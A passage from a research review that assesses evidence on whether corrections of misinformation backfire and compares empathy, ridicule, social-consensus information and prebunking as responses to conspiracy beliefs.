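Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in spring 2006 with a shorter correction and a statement that no longer mentioned hiding the weapons. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had them. They suggested that conservatives may have cared less about the war by then, that the Bush administration had stopped relying on the weapons to justify it, or that the simpler wording left less room for argument. The correction did not work on conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them.

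Three further experiments gave mixed results:

- A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired. Agreement among the 60 conservatives rose from 36% to 67%.
- A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on centrists and conservatives but had no detectable effect on liberals.
- The last experiment tested something closer to a conspiracy theory, the film-maker Michael Moore's claim that the United States went to war in Afghanistan because the energy company Unocal wanted a gas pipeline there. It produced no significant results of importance, and the article mentions it only in a footnote.

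The article concluded cautiously that corrections can fail and sometimes make matters worse. The popular version was much stronger. ABC News, for example, told its audience that people ignore contrary facts or twist them to fit their positions. Researchers also treated the effect as established. As late as 2017, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, an article on climate misinformation, described the worldview effect as perhaps the most pervasive kind of backfire.

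### The flyer that nobody published

The evidence for the familiarity version was weaker. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* that the most cited evidence for it is an unpublished manuscript from 2007, which other researchers know through a summary in a published chapter. In that study, participants read a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they misremembered some of the myths as facts and had less favourable attitudes to the vaccine than people who had never seen the flyer.

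Ullrich Ecker, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his colleagues tested for a backfire effect among people who had never met the false claim, where it should be strongest. In the first experiment of *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, participants who read only a fact-check relied on the false claim slightly more a week later than a control group that had read neither the claim nor the fact-check. The researchers then preregistered a second experiment to reproduce this result, adding an immediate test in which they expected no backfire. According to Swire-Thompson and colleagues, the whole series showed that corrections of unfamiliar claims generally did not increase belief in them.

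A 2017 study also reported that vaccine corrections backfired. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) repeated the study with several improvements. The researchers measured beliefs before and after the correction, and used several questions for each outcome instead of one. They also added a version that listed the myths, labelled as myths, without any facts, because this should be the most likely to backfire. The version with both myths and facts reduced misconceptions, and no version increased them, either immediately or a week later.

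### Larger tests of the worldview effect

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* by Wood and Porter (2016, final version 2019) is the most extensive search for worldview backfire. In five experiments with more than 10,100 participants, they tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised ones where Nyhan and Reifler's theory predicts backfire. None of the corrections backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections produced a significant improvement on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

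An earlier version of the study covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. It found one backfire, again on Iraq's weapons, and a simpler phrasing of the correction removed it, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2016). Nyhan and Reifler's Iraq effect also disappeared when they simplified their materials. This suggests that the original result was partly due to its wording, although the wording was not the only thing that changed between their two tests.

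*Processing political misinformation* (2017) also found no sign of a worldview backfire in two experiments on Donald Trump's claims. In both, participants' belief in false claims stayed below its starting level after an explanation.

Nyhan and Reifler joined the replication effort themselves. With Wood and Porter, they tested a correction of a Trump statement about crime. The correction made beliefs more accurate among supporters of both presidential candidates. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) later wrote that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" and noted that even the original article had found them in only two of its five studies.

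False beliefs can last even if corrections rarely backfire. In a 2015 poll, 42% of Americans still thought that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that false beliefs last because the effects of corrections fade, politicians and media keep repeating the false claims, and fact-checks seldom reach the people who need them. Belief that Barack Obama was born in the United States rose after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but was back at its earlier level by 2012. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

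### How noise imitates a backfire

A correction could make a group's beliefs more accurate on average while strengthening some people's belief in the conspiracy. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?*, a blog review of the research, gives a hypothetical example of 100 people who think the Moon landing was fake. After a fact-check, 20 accept the landing, 70 stay as they were and 10 become surer that it was fake. The average improves, but the correction has apparently backfired for one person in ten. However, some people would have rated their belief higher the second time even without the fact-check.

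Suppose a correction lowers belief ratings by 5 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and individual changes are normally distributed around this average with a standard deviation of 15. About 37% of people's ratings will then rise, because that share of a normal distribution lies more than a third of a standard deviation (5 points) above the average. This would happen even if the correction lowered everyone's real belief by exactly 5 points and the rest of the variation were random error in the ratings.

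The share of people who move the wrong way after a correction is therefore informative only when compared with the same share in a group that received no correction. The table assumes the same standard deviation in both groups.

| Change in rating | No correction | Correction that lowers belief by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise | 50% | 37% |
| A rise of more than 10 points | 25% | 16% |

In real surveys, many people give the same answer twice, so fewer move in either direction, but the comparison works the same way.

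Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared changes in belief with and without corrections in two experiments with 388 and 532 American adults. Participants rated 21 false claims from 0 to 10 and rated them again three weeks later. Only one group read a correction after each first rating. The researchers counted a rise of two points or more as a possible backfire, because somebody who hesitates between 7 and 8 can easily move by one point. In the first experiment, belief rose by that much in 24% of the ratings without a correction and 13% of those with one. In the second, the figures were 25% and 14% (the article's text appears to swap them, since its statistical test and conclusion both put the higher figure in the uncorrected group). Belief did not rise significantly more often with a correction than without one for any of the 21 claims.

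Just reading a claim twice can increase belief in it, so the uncorrected group was not a perfect baseline. Its average belief did rise slightly over the three weeks. The researchers therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the uncorrected group's first ratings, and the corrected group's ratings were still far lower (d = 1.18 and 1.16).

The apparent backfires clustered on claims that people rated inconsistently. Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured each claim's reliability, meaning how closely the uncorrected group's two ratings agreed. Differences in reliability accounted for 37% of the variation in backfire rates between claims in one experiment and 53% in the other. Some connection is almost inevitable, since unstable ratings produce more large rises as well as more large falls, but it shows how an unreliable question can create the appearance of an effect. Contrary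 to the worldview explanation, claims that people considered important or believed strongly at the start did not backfire more often.

Random measurement error may explain much of the older evidence for backfire. A 2020 review of 31 studies by Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that half of the 72 outcome measures consisted of a single question. These produced 81% of the reported backfires, including every familiarity backfire. Single questions are noisier because averaging several cancels out some of the random error. The review also found that worldview backfires appeared only in subgroups, which differed from study to study. When researchers check many subgroups with a noisy question, at least one is likely to show a backfire by chance.

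These results don't rule out that corrections backfire for some people. A few of the 13% could be real cases, outweighed by the larger number of people whom the corrections helped. To find them, researchers would have to test people repeatedly and see whether the same ones kept moving the wrong way.

### A preprint that counts backfire rates

In *When Truth Misleads*, a preprint about 45 students in Austria, Müller and Holzinger (2026) conclude that conventional fact-checking can harden false beliefs, a return to the older, more pessimistic view. The students rated three claims from 0 to 10 before and after one of three tasks: reading fact-checks, comparing several perspectives on each claim, or, in the control group, writing down their own arguments for and against. The backfire rate, defined as the share of ratings that moved away from the truth, was 39.3% after fact-checks and 13.6% after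 the comparison of perspectives.

The backfire rate was 25.9% (15 of 58 ratings) in the control group, which received no correction, and 13 percentage points higher (22 of 56) after fact-checks. If every rating came from a different person, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The evidence is weaker than that because each student supplied up to three ratings. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly either.

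A more serious problem is that the preprint is inconsistent about whether the claim about vaccines and DNA is true. The results section treats it as true, so a lower rating counts as a move away from the truth. The appendix gives the claim as "Vaccines alter the human genetic material" and labels it false. If the appendix is right, the largest apparent backfire in the study was a successful correction. The table shows the published average changes, with positive numbers for movement towards the truth. The last row recalculates the overall average with the vaccine claim scored as false.

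| Claim | Fact-check | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 5G networks damage health | +1.00 | +0.32 |
| City trees significantly reduce air pollution | −0.68 | −0.53 |
| Vaccines and human DNA | −1.42 | −0.20 |
| All three, as published | −0.39 | −0.14 |
| All three, with the vaccine claim scored as false | +0.57 | 0.00 |

The result for trees is doubtful too. The preprint scores the claim as true, but the fact-check says the effect is limited and that trees can worsen pollution in narrow streets, so a student who lowered their rating after reading it had probably understood it. Ratings also fell almost as much in the control group.

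Müller and Holzinger's theory predicts that corrections from mainstream institutions will backfire among people who distrust those institutions. Only five of the 45 students in the study distrusted them. Those of the five who read fact-checks did not change on average, and one of their six ratings moved in the direction classed as wrong in the preprint. The study therefore offers little evidence about distrustful readers, and if the appendix is right, its main result is in the opposite direction.

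### Harms with better support

A correction can do harm without strengthening the belief it addresses. In a randomised trial published in *Pediatrics* in 2014, Nyhan, Reifler and two colleagues gave American parents various pro-vaccination messages. Correcting the claim that vaccines cause autism reduced belief in it, but also reduced the intention to vaccinate a future child among the parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines. None of the messages increased that intention. The blogger emilskeptic (2014) concluded that researchers need to measure intention as well as belief, because otherwise they would count such a message as a success.

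One possible reason is that parents who lose one argument against vaccination think of others. Nyhan and Reifler proposed the same process of arguing back in 2010, but here the parents would give up the particular claim and defend their general attitude. Like the earlier backfires, this finding is weaker because it comes from a subgroup. In a 2015 study of the flu vaccine, Nyhan and Reifler reported a similar fall in intention to vaccinate among people who worried about side effects. *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) reports an attempt to replicate Nyhan and Reifler's work, which Swire-Thompson and colleagues list among the failures to find a backfire.

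A newer trial, *Different vaccination debunking interventions* (Morgan, Kornides and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the format of a message can make people less willing to get vaccinated. Some experts had advised against stating a myth first because they feared this would make it more memorable. About 890 US adults with concerns about vaccine safety saw a myth followed by a fact, a myth between two facts, a fact alone, or no message. None of the formats lowered the intention to get a COVID-19 booster, according to Penn Medicine, the researchers' institution. The myth followed by a fact increased it. CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests* reports that this increase appeared among people who had already completed their first course of vaccination. They had worries but had accepted the vaccine before, so they are a milder test than the most hostile parents in the 2014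 trial.

Corrections can also weaken true beliefs. John Carey, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, and colleagues including Nyhan tested corrections in Brazil after the Zika epidemic, during which conspiracy theories about the disease had spread widely. They reported in 2020 that the corrections failed to reduce the false beliefs they targeted and made people less willing to accept some true facts about Zika. Corrections about yellow fever, which Brazilians knew better, worked more as intended. Perhaps people who know little about a disease take a correction as a sign that much of what they have heard is unreliable.

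This is a loss of discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A study that measures belief only in false claims cannot detect it, because a message that makes people doubt everything will look like an improvement. The Brazilian results come from one country and concern an unfamiliar disease, so they do not show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to include true statements in any test of a correction. Other side effects need other measures, since someone corrected in public may believe the claim less but go on to share worse material.

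### Committed conspiracy believers

Most of this research leaves out the people for whom a backfire seems most plausible. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not recruit extreme conspiracy believers, such as followers of QAnon, the theory that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child abusers. They point out that the great majority of studies reporting a backfire also used convenience samples. We can therefore learn little about committed believers from the evidence for or against the effect.

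In both Stasielowicz's meta-analysis and Stagnaro's election course, people with stronger beliefs changed at least as much as others. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and many of them were far from certain. Somebody who rates a theory at 60 and agrees to read a long text may react quite differently from somebody who has spent years defending it among like-minded friends.

Probably few committed believers have taken part in tests designed to detect backfire, though nobody has a good count. Nyhan and Reifler's closest look at strongly committed people involved eight conservatives, and Müller and Holzinger had five distrustful students spread over three groups. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a study would need about 140 committed believers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point rise in belief.

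A backfire would also be invisible in believers who start at 100 on the rating scale, because their ratings cannot go higher. Any random movement would look like a successful correction. To test these believers, researchers would need measures that could still rise, such as how much the believers would bet on the theory, how often they defend it or how much time they spend on it.

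## Empathy, ridicule and information about what others believe

Corrections rarely backfire, but people who feel threatened by one may still argue back, which could explain why rebuttals change minds less than their evidence seems to warrant. If so, a change of tone might help where more facts would not. For example, a patient whose doctor first agrees that a worry is reasonable has less to defend and less reason to look for flaws in what the doctor says next. The patient may also come to trust the doctor, which matters if the patient believes doctors are hiding something.

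The argument for ridicule is that people don't want to belong to a group that others laugh at, so mockery might make them drop a belief they hold loosely. Telling believers how few people agree with them also puts social pressure on them, but without insulting them.

### Three meanings of empathy

Experiments on "empathy" test at least three different things:

- Warmth towards the believer means listening, asking questions and replying kindly.
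- Empathy for the accused means asking the believer to imagine being the target of the theory, such as a Jewish person who hears that Jews secretly run the banks.
- Affirmation means telling the believer that the motive behind the belief is reasonable and then refuting the belief itself.

Warmth and affirmation could both make a believer feel less threatened, but empathy for the people they accuse could make them feel more threatened, because it implies that they have been unfair. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, complain that some papers on empathy are unclear about whether the empathy is for the victims or for their attacker.

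### A comparison of reason, ridicule and empathy

In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (2016), Orosz, Krekó and colleagues tested three replies to the same conspiracy theory on a Hungarian internet panel in autumn 2014. Participants listened to a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that Jews secretly control the world, that bankers exploit Hungary and that the European Union is an oppressive power. They then rated eight statements on these themes, heard one of four randomly assigned recordings, and rated the statements again.

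The rational reply answered the speech with figures and pointed out its logical flaws. The ridiculing reply covered the same flaws but mocked people who believe such theories, grouping them with believers in lizard men. The empathetic reply asked listeners to feel for the people accused and compared the theories about Jews with the persecution of the early Christians. The control group heard a weather forecast. The analysis included the 709 of 813 participants who listened to the end.

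| Reply | Fall in belief within the group (d) | Gap from the control group afterwards (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Ridiculing | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Empathetic towards the accused | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The same six figures appear in the review by O'Mahony and colleagues, so its entries for counterarguments, ridicule and empathy seem to rest on this one experiment. The review classed the questionnaire as a measure of general conspiracy thinking, but the questionnaire's statements covered the themes of the speech. A mismatch between the speech and the questionnaire therefore doesn't explain the small effects.

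The figures in the last column are larger partly because the groups differed slightly at the start. About half of the 0.27 difference existed before anyone heard the rational reply, so the first column is the better guide. A fall of 0.13 standard deviations is about 4 points on a 0–100 scale.

Belief fell by a statistically significant amount only after the rational and ridiculing replies. Orosz and colleagues do not report a direct test of ridicule against empathy for the accused, so these results don't establish that ridicule works better. A rough calculation from their figures puts the difference near the threshold for significance. They also conclude that a speaker who seemed competent had more success, but in their analysis the fall in belief did not depend significantly on how competent the speaker seemed.

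The experiment is weak evidence that ridicule works. The mocking speech also contained logical objections, which may have caused the effect. Participants came from the general public, and their average belief was close to the middle of the scale. Someone mildly sympathetic to a theory can easily disown its believers when a speaker mocks them, but a committed believer can more easily dismiss the speaker as a fool. The article reports that the rational reply worked on both strong and weak believers, but is unclear about whether ridicule did too.

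Other research gives little reason to prefer mockery. Ridicule tended to work less well in Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, and a hostile tone made almost no difference in Schmid and Werner's debates. Schirch and colleagues found mixed results for humour in replies to hateful content. It eased hostility among players of online games. But in a small experiment, a humorous one-minute video was no more effective than a serious one, and in some cases humour made viewers quicker to react to hateful posts.

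### Empathy for the targets of racist posts

The best-known success for empathy comes from a field experiment on Twitter. In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages to receive either no reply or one of three kinds of counterspeech, a public reply to a harmful post. The replies appealed to empathy, used humour or warned of consequences. The empathetic replies encouraged users to feel for the people they had attacked (Gemperli, *Empathy-Based Counter Speech Can Reduce Hate Speech*). The same kind of empathy did not significantly change belief in Hungary.

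Users who received the empathetic reply deleted more of their earlier hateful posts (0.2 standard deviations) and wrote fewer new ones over the next four weeks (0.1 standard deviations). Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* describes the second result as about one-third fewer racist or xenophobic posts, which sounds much larger. Both descriptions can be right. Suppose users in the control group average 3 such posts each, with a standard deviation of 10 because a few people write dozens. A drop of one post per person is then a one-third reduction, but only 0.1 standard deviations.

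Hangartner and colleagues measured hate speech, not whether anybody's beliefs changed. Someone who believes that a minority is plotting against the country might delete a post out of embarrassment, or learn to keep quiet on Twitter, without changing their mind. The experiment therefore supports empathy for the accused as a way to reduce abuse, but provides very little evidence about conspiracy beliefs.

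### The empathetic refutational interview

Researchers have tested affirmation most carefully in work on vaccines. Dawn Holford, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, led the development of the empathetic refutational interview, a structured conversation for doctors and nurses. It borrows from motivational interviewing, a counselling style in which the professional resists the urge to correct, listens, and helps patients explore their own reasons for change. But motivational interviewing does not address misinformation, as Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, so the new interview adds a refutation.

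Holford (2022), in *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview*, bases the method on "attitude roots", the motives underneath a person's stated arguments. One patient may refuse a vaccine because they tend to suspect secret plots, and another because they dislike government control. Evidence of safety may not reach either motive. The doctor should still begin by offering vaccination as the normal next step, since this works better than asking whether the patient would like to discuss it. If the patient objects, the interview has four steps:

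1. The doctor asks about the patient's concerns and listens for the motive behind them. Explaining a position in detail may also show patients that they understand it less well than they thought.
2. The doctor affirms whatever is reasonable in the concern. A doctor can agree that some medicines are overprescribed without agreeing that vaccines are.
3. The doctor refutes the mistaken claim in a way that fits the patient's motive.
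4. The doctor gives facts about the vaccine.

*The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (2024) reports four experiments with 2,545 people, most of them opposed to vaccination or undecided. In the first step of the interview, participants either explained their position in detail or just listed their reasons. In two of the three experiments that compared these approaches, support for the anti-vaccine argument changed by about the same amount in both groups.

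To test affirmation, the researchers had participants read a scripted exchange between a patient called Tom and a Dr Jones. In the second experiment, with 1,100 people, the doctor either just asserted that vaccines are safe and effective, or affirmed Tom's concern and then refuted his argument. Readers found the affirming reply much more compelling (5.18 compared with 3.72 on a scale from 1 to 7). Support for Tom's anti-vaccine position was almost the same in both groups (3.45 and 3.42).

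The third experiment tested all the steps together on 519 people who strongly supported the anti-vaccine arguments they read about, rating them above 6 out of 7 on average. Participants again found the affirming doctor far more compelling, by 1.9 points. Vaccine acceptance rose by 0.24 points after the full interview and by 0.16 in the control group. The difference of 0.08 points was statistically significant (p = 0.046) but small, at about 0.06 standard deviations.

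In both experiments, only the affirming doctor gave reasons, so the gap in ratings may have had little to do with empathy. The fourth experiment addressed this by adding a cold refutation, which began with "That's not true" and then made the same argument in stiffer language.

| Rating of Dr Jones | Bare assertion | Cold refutation | Affirming refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the reply (1 to 7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 |
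| How compelling the reply was (1 to 7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 |
| Openness to hearing more (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 |
| Trust in the doctor (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 |

The affirming version scored highest on every question, but its only statistically significant lead was over the cold refutation, in support for the reply. With about 165 people in each of these two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a modest gain in trust or openness.

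Acceptance of vaccines rose by 0.15 points in the group that received only the facts about vaccines, 0.13 after the full interview, 0.09 after the cold refutation and 0.02 in the control group. Increases in willingness to get a yearly COVID-19 booster followed the same order. The differences between the three active groups are too small to rank them. Still, the full interview was designed around empathy and did no better than a plain list of facts, which suggests that empathy isn't what changes people's minds.

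### Whether warmth changes belief

Warmth seems to affect what people think of the speaker much more than what they think of the claim. Five preregistered studies by Julia Minson and colleagues, which Douglas and colleagues describe in their review, are consistent with this. The researchers trained supporters of vaccination in "conversational receptiveness", which involves showing that one has listened to the other side and is open to it. Vaccine-hesitant people judged the trained writers more reasonable and trustworthy than writers who had tried to be as persuasive as possible, and were more willing to talk with them about vaccines. Being willing to talk with someone does not necessarily lead to agreeing with them.

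That willingness could still matter a lot outside the laboratory. Participants in an experiment usually read the whole message because they are paid to, while a believer talking with family can walk away. Suppose an argument lowers belief by 10 points in anyone who hears it out. If 30 of 100 believers stay for a cold version and 60 stay for a warm one, the cold version lowers average belief by 3 points and the warm one by 6, even though both are equally persuasive to those who stay. An experiment that makes everyone read to the end cannot detect this benefit.

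There is little evidence from real conversations. Douglas and colleagues recommend an open and non-confrontational manner with conspiracy believers, but they draw partly on the experience of people who work with radicalised individuals, and they say that research on such one-to-one conversations is very limited. On vaccination, Holford and colleagues cite a study in which patients of professionals trained in the interview became more willing to vaccinate and booked more appointments than patients of untrained professionals. This is stronger evidence than ratings of a fictional doctor, but the training also covers how to refute false claims, so it is unclear from this result how much the empathy contributed.

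Training can easily change the tone of a conversation without changing much else. In *A randomized controlled trial of empathetic refutational learning*, 347 British and Finnish health professionals read either examples of the interview or a standard facts-based approach. The interview group used more affirmations afterwards but did not correct misconceptions or give facts significantly more often. Holford and colleagues also compared a one-hour training module in the interview with an ordinary communication module among 61 staff at immunisation training days. Both groups became more confident and felt better prepared to answer misconceptions, with no significant difference between them.

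On this evidence, affirmation and a kind manner are worth using because they take little effort and may keep a believer listening, but these trials have not shown that they lower belief by themselves. AI conversations allow a cleaner test because researchers can remove the rapport and keep the arguments.

### What believers think other people believe

Many conspiracy believers think that most people agree with them. *Overconfidently conspiratorial* reports eight studies with 4,181 US adults, covering claims such as that the Moon landings were faked. Participants believed the conspiracy claims 12% of the time, but when they did, they thought they were in the majority 93% of the time, according to Slashdot's *Conspiracy Theorists Don't Realize They're On the Fringe*. For example, 8% believed that the shooting at Sandy Hook, an American primary school, was a "false flag", meaning that somebody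 staged it to put the blame elsewhere. They estimated that 61% of people agreed with them.

Overestimating how much others believe a conspiracy theory could help to sustain belief in it. People who are unsure what to think often look at what others think, and a view that seems common also seems safer to hold. *If they believe, then so shall I* (2021) surveyed 485 British students, members of the public and parents. Participants overestimated how much others believed conspiracy theories. Those who attributed stronger belief to their own groups tended to believe more strongly themselves, but what they thought an outside group believed made no difference.

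These surveys cannot show whether people adopt a theory because they think their friends accept it, or accept it for other reasons and then assume their friends do too. *People who believe conspiracy theories overestimate how many others agree* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments reported in the *European Journal of Social Psychology* that provide better evidence. Reading a conspiracy theory raised people's estimates of how many others believed it. In one experiment, showing participants statistics on how few people actually endorsed the claims lowered their own belief.

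A related preprint on false claims in general, *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It*, found that exposure to a false claim increased people's belief that others accept it as much as it increased their own belief. Telling people what others actually believe reduced both. So did tips on judging the reliability of media content, which need not mention anyone else's opinion. The tips may have made people doubt the claim first and then assume that others doubted it too. If so, people misjudge the consensus at least partly because they believe the claim, and correcting their estimate would address an effect of that belief rather than its cause.

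This method may work less well with committed believers. Pummerer, Fock and colleagues (2024), in *Conspiracy beliefs and majority influence*, note that people with conspiracy beliefs tend to follow social norms less and have a stronger need to feel unique. Someone who takes pride in seeing through a lie that fools everybody else may be pleased to hear that only 8% agree, or may distrust the pollster. If people care mainly about their own groups, as the British surveys suggest, a national figure may not sway a believer whose friends all share the theory.

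The method also depends on the belief being rare. It suits the Sandy Hook theory, but belief that fraud decided the 2020 election was common in Change Research's poll and is probably even more common among Republicans. An accurate figure could then reassure believers that many people agree with them. Even a low figure does not show whether the plot took place. Early in the Watergate scandal, a poll showing that few Americans suspected the White House could have been used just as well to argue against a theory that was true.

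## Warnings given in advance (prebunking)

Prebunking is meant to reach people before they hear a claim, because a later rebuttal has to compete with a claim they may already use to explain events. The idea comes from William McGuire, an American social psychologist who developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A weakened virus prepares the immune system for the real one, and McGuire thought that hearing a weak argument refuted could similarly prepare people for stronger arguments.

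### How inoculation is supposed to work

An election office could turn the rebuttal of the smuggled-ballots rumour into a prebunk. A week before the vote, it would warn people that somebody will probably try to mislead them about the count. In McGuire's theory, this warning creates a sense of threat, which people need because they rarely prepare to defend a belief that seems safe. The office would then show a weak version of the argument, such as a post that says "Thousands of votes appeared at 3 a.m.!" and leaves out the postal ballots. Finally, it would refute the post with the rebuttal's facts about postal ballots. Voters who follow the refutation have practised a reply, so they should find it easier to answer a more polished version of the rumour on election night.

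*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the refutation as the step that weakens the argument, much as a laboratory weakens a virus for a vaccine. Inoculation can be passive, where people read or watch a refutation written by someone else, or active, where they work out the arguments or tricks for themselves, usually in a game.

The example above prebunks a single claim. It can give voters the exact facts they will need, but somebody has to predict the rumour, and facts about postal ballots won't help against a rumour about hacked voting machines. The alternative is to teach the techniques that many false claims share, such as fake experts or frightening language. One lesson could cover rumours that nobody has thought of yet. However, people have to notice the technique in a new case, and even then they may not know whether the claim is true.

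### A film about September 11 and arguments about vaccines

Banas and Miller (2013) tested inoculation against a conspiracy film. Their 312 participants watched 40 minutes of *Loose Change: Final Cut*, which blames people inside the US government for the attacks of September 11, 2001. Before the film, some participants received a message that answered its claims with facts, some received a message about its faulty logic, and a control group received neither. Both messages made people more resistant to the film, and the factual one worked better. The effects, 1.31 for the factual message and 0.91 for the logic message, are at the top of O'Mahony and colleagues' ranking.

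Such figures measure how much of the film's influence the messages prevented, not how far they lowered anybody's belief. Suppose the film raises belief from 20 to 50 in unprotected viewers and from 20 to 28 in inoculated ones. The inoculation's effect is then 22 points, although both groups finish with a stronger belief than they started with. A rebuttal tested on people who already believe the theory cannot produce an effect this way, so the two kinds of effect size are hard to compare.

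Banas and Miller also warned some participants beforehand that the inoculation was itself an attempt to influence them. This "metainoculation" made the inoculation less effective. The result fits McGuire's theory, since a prebunk is also an attempt to persuade and people can prepare to resist it. The effect is a problem in practice because promoters of conspiracy theories often tell their followers to expect official denials ("they will call this misinformation"), which is a kind of inoculation against the prebunk.

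In two studies, Jolley and Douglas (2017) had participants read arguments for and against conspiracy theories about vaccines, varying which came first. The arguments against the theories increased people's intention to vaccinate an imaginary child, but only when they came first. Weaker belief in the theories and less fear of vaccines statistically accounted for the increase. Jolley and Douglas concluded that these theories may be difficult to correct once people have accepted them. However, their participants had only just read the theories, so the studies cannot show how a prebunk would compare with a rebuttal for someone who has believed a theory for years.

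### Fighting a conspiracy theory with a conspiracy

Organised groups secretly spread some conspiracy theories for their own ends. In *Fighting fire with fire*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling people about such a group would protect them against believing the theory. They call the idea of such a group a meta-conspiracy. It should appeal to people who enjoy uncovering hidden plots, and it explains where the original theory came from.

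Their first study recruited 720 Americans through Reddit in January 2022. Three groups read that the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments had secretly coordinated to spread conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines. One group read this before a text promoting such theories, one read it after, and one read it without that text. A fourth group read only the conspiracy text, and a fifth read nothing. Belief in the vaccine theories did not differ significantly between the five groups. Average belief was only 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the conspiracy text had not increased it, so there was almost no belief to reduce and no increase to prevent.

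The second study, by Biddlestone and colleagues, was a fairer test of the idea. They recruited 1,077 Americans, of whom 540 accepted climate change, 75 were sceptical and 462 denied it. One group read an article about how the Koch brothers, who owned a large fossil fuel business, secretly worked with media companies to spread climate conspiracy theories. It advised readers to "Follow the money!" Another group read a standard prebunk about misinformation from the fossil fuel industry, adapted from one that had worked in the 2017 research in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*. Both groups then read a text accusing climate scientists of lying to get research money. A third group read only that text, and a control group read about how scientists measure past temperatures.

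Average belief in climate conspiracy theories was 3.75 out of 7, which left plenty of room for change, but again the groups did not differ significantly. Neither prebunk changed people's intention to reduce their carbon footprint. Both increased belief in the meta-conspiracy, the Koch article by 0.30 standard deviations and the standard version by 0.31. But the text attacking climate scientists also increased it, by 0.22, so the prebunks' effect is hard to interpret.

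With about 260 people in each group, the study could reliably detect differences of roughly 0.25 standard deviations or more. The paper puts the limit at 0.14, which looks too low for groups of this size. An effect as large as those in the September 11 experiment would have been easy to detect, but an effect of 0.16, the average in Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, could easily have been missed. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that climate beliefs have become more political since the earlier successes. They also cite research in which conspiracy theories about health persuaded readers only when the researchers had invented them. If most people have already made up their minds about a famous theory, one more article will hardly change their views, and a prebunk against that article will appear to have no effect.

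### Games and short videos

The best-known attempt to teach misinformation techniques is *Bad News*, a free browser game that more than a million people have played. Players run a fake news operation and try to win followers without losing credibility. They learn six techniques by using them: discrediting opponents, emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. The humorous, exaggerated examples are meant to work like the weakened dose in a vaccine, building resistance without persuading players. A similar game, *Go Viral!*, covers misinformation about COVID-19. In most evaluations, players rate the reliability of headlines before and after the game, and they usually rate false headlines as less reliable afterwards.

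Videos can reach many more people, because nobody has to decide to play a game. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, who helped to create *Bad News*, and his colleagues published tests of five short videos about emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. After six randomised experiments online, they ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 5 million US users saw them. Within a day, YouTube showed a headline to some of these users and to a control group who hadn't seen the advertisements, and asked which technique it used. Among the 22,632 people who answered, viewers identified the technique about 5% more often on average than the control group.

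This is good evidence that an advertisement can teach something to people who did not choose to take a lesson. But the YouTube question tested whether viewers recognised a technique, not whether they believed the headline. An emotional claim such as "Corrupt officials let babies die to protect a drug company" could be true, and a calm one such as "Officials delayed publication of the trial data at the manufacturer's request" could be false. A believer could pass the test on emotional language and keep every belief, or notice the technique only in the other side's posts. A player of *Bad News* who learns to treat every alleged plot as manipulation would also reject true reports, such as the early ones about Watergate.

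People's choice of what to read may be easier to change than their beliefs. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) inoculated participants against dubious experts on climate change and genetically modified food, then let them choose news to read. The inoculated participants clicked on fewer unreliable headlines. A pooled analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation made misinformation less credible (d = 0.36) but did not significantly change people's intention to share it.

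### Better judgement or more doubt

If people rate false headlines as less reliable after playing a game, they may have become better at telling true from false, or they may trust everything less. Signal detection theory can separate the two. It assumes that headlines vary in how true they seem to a reader. True headlines seem truer on average than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The reader picks a cut-off and judges every headline below it false. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the reader puts the cut-off.

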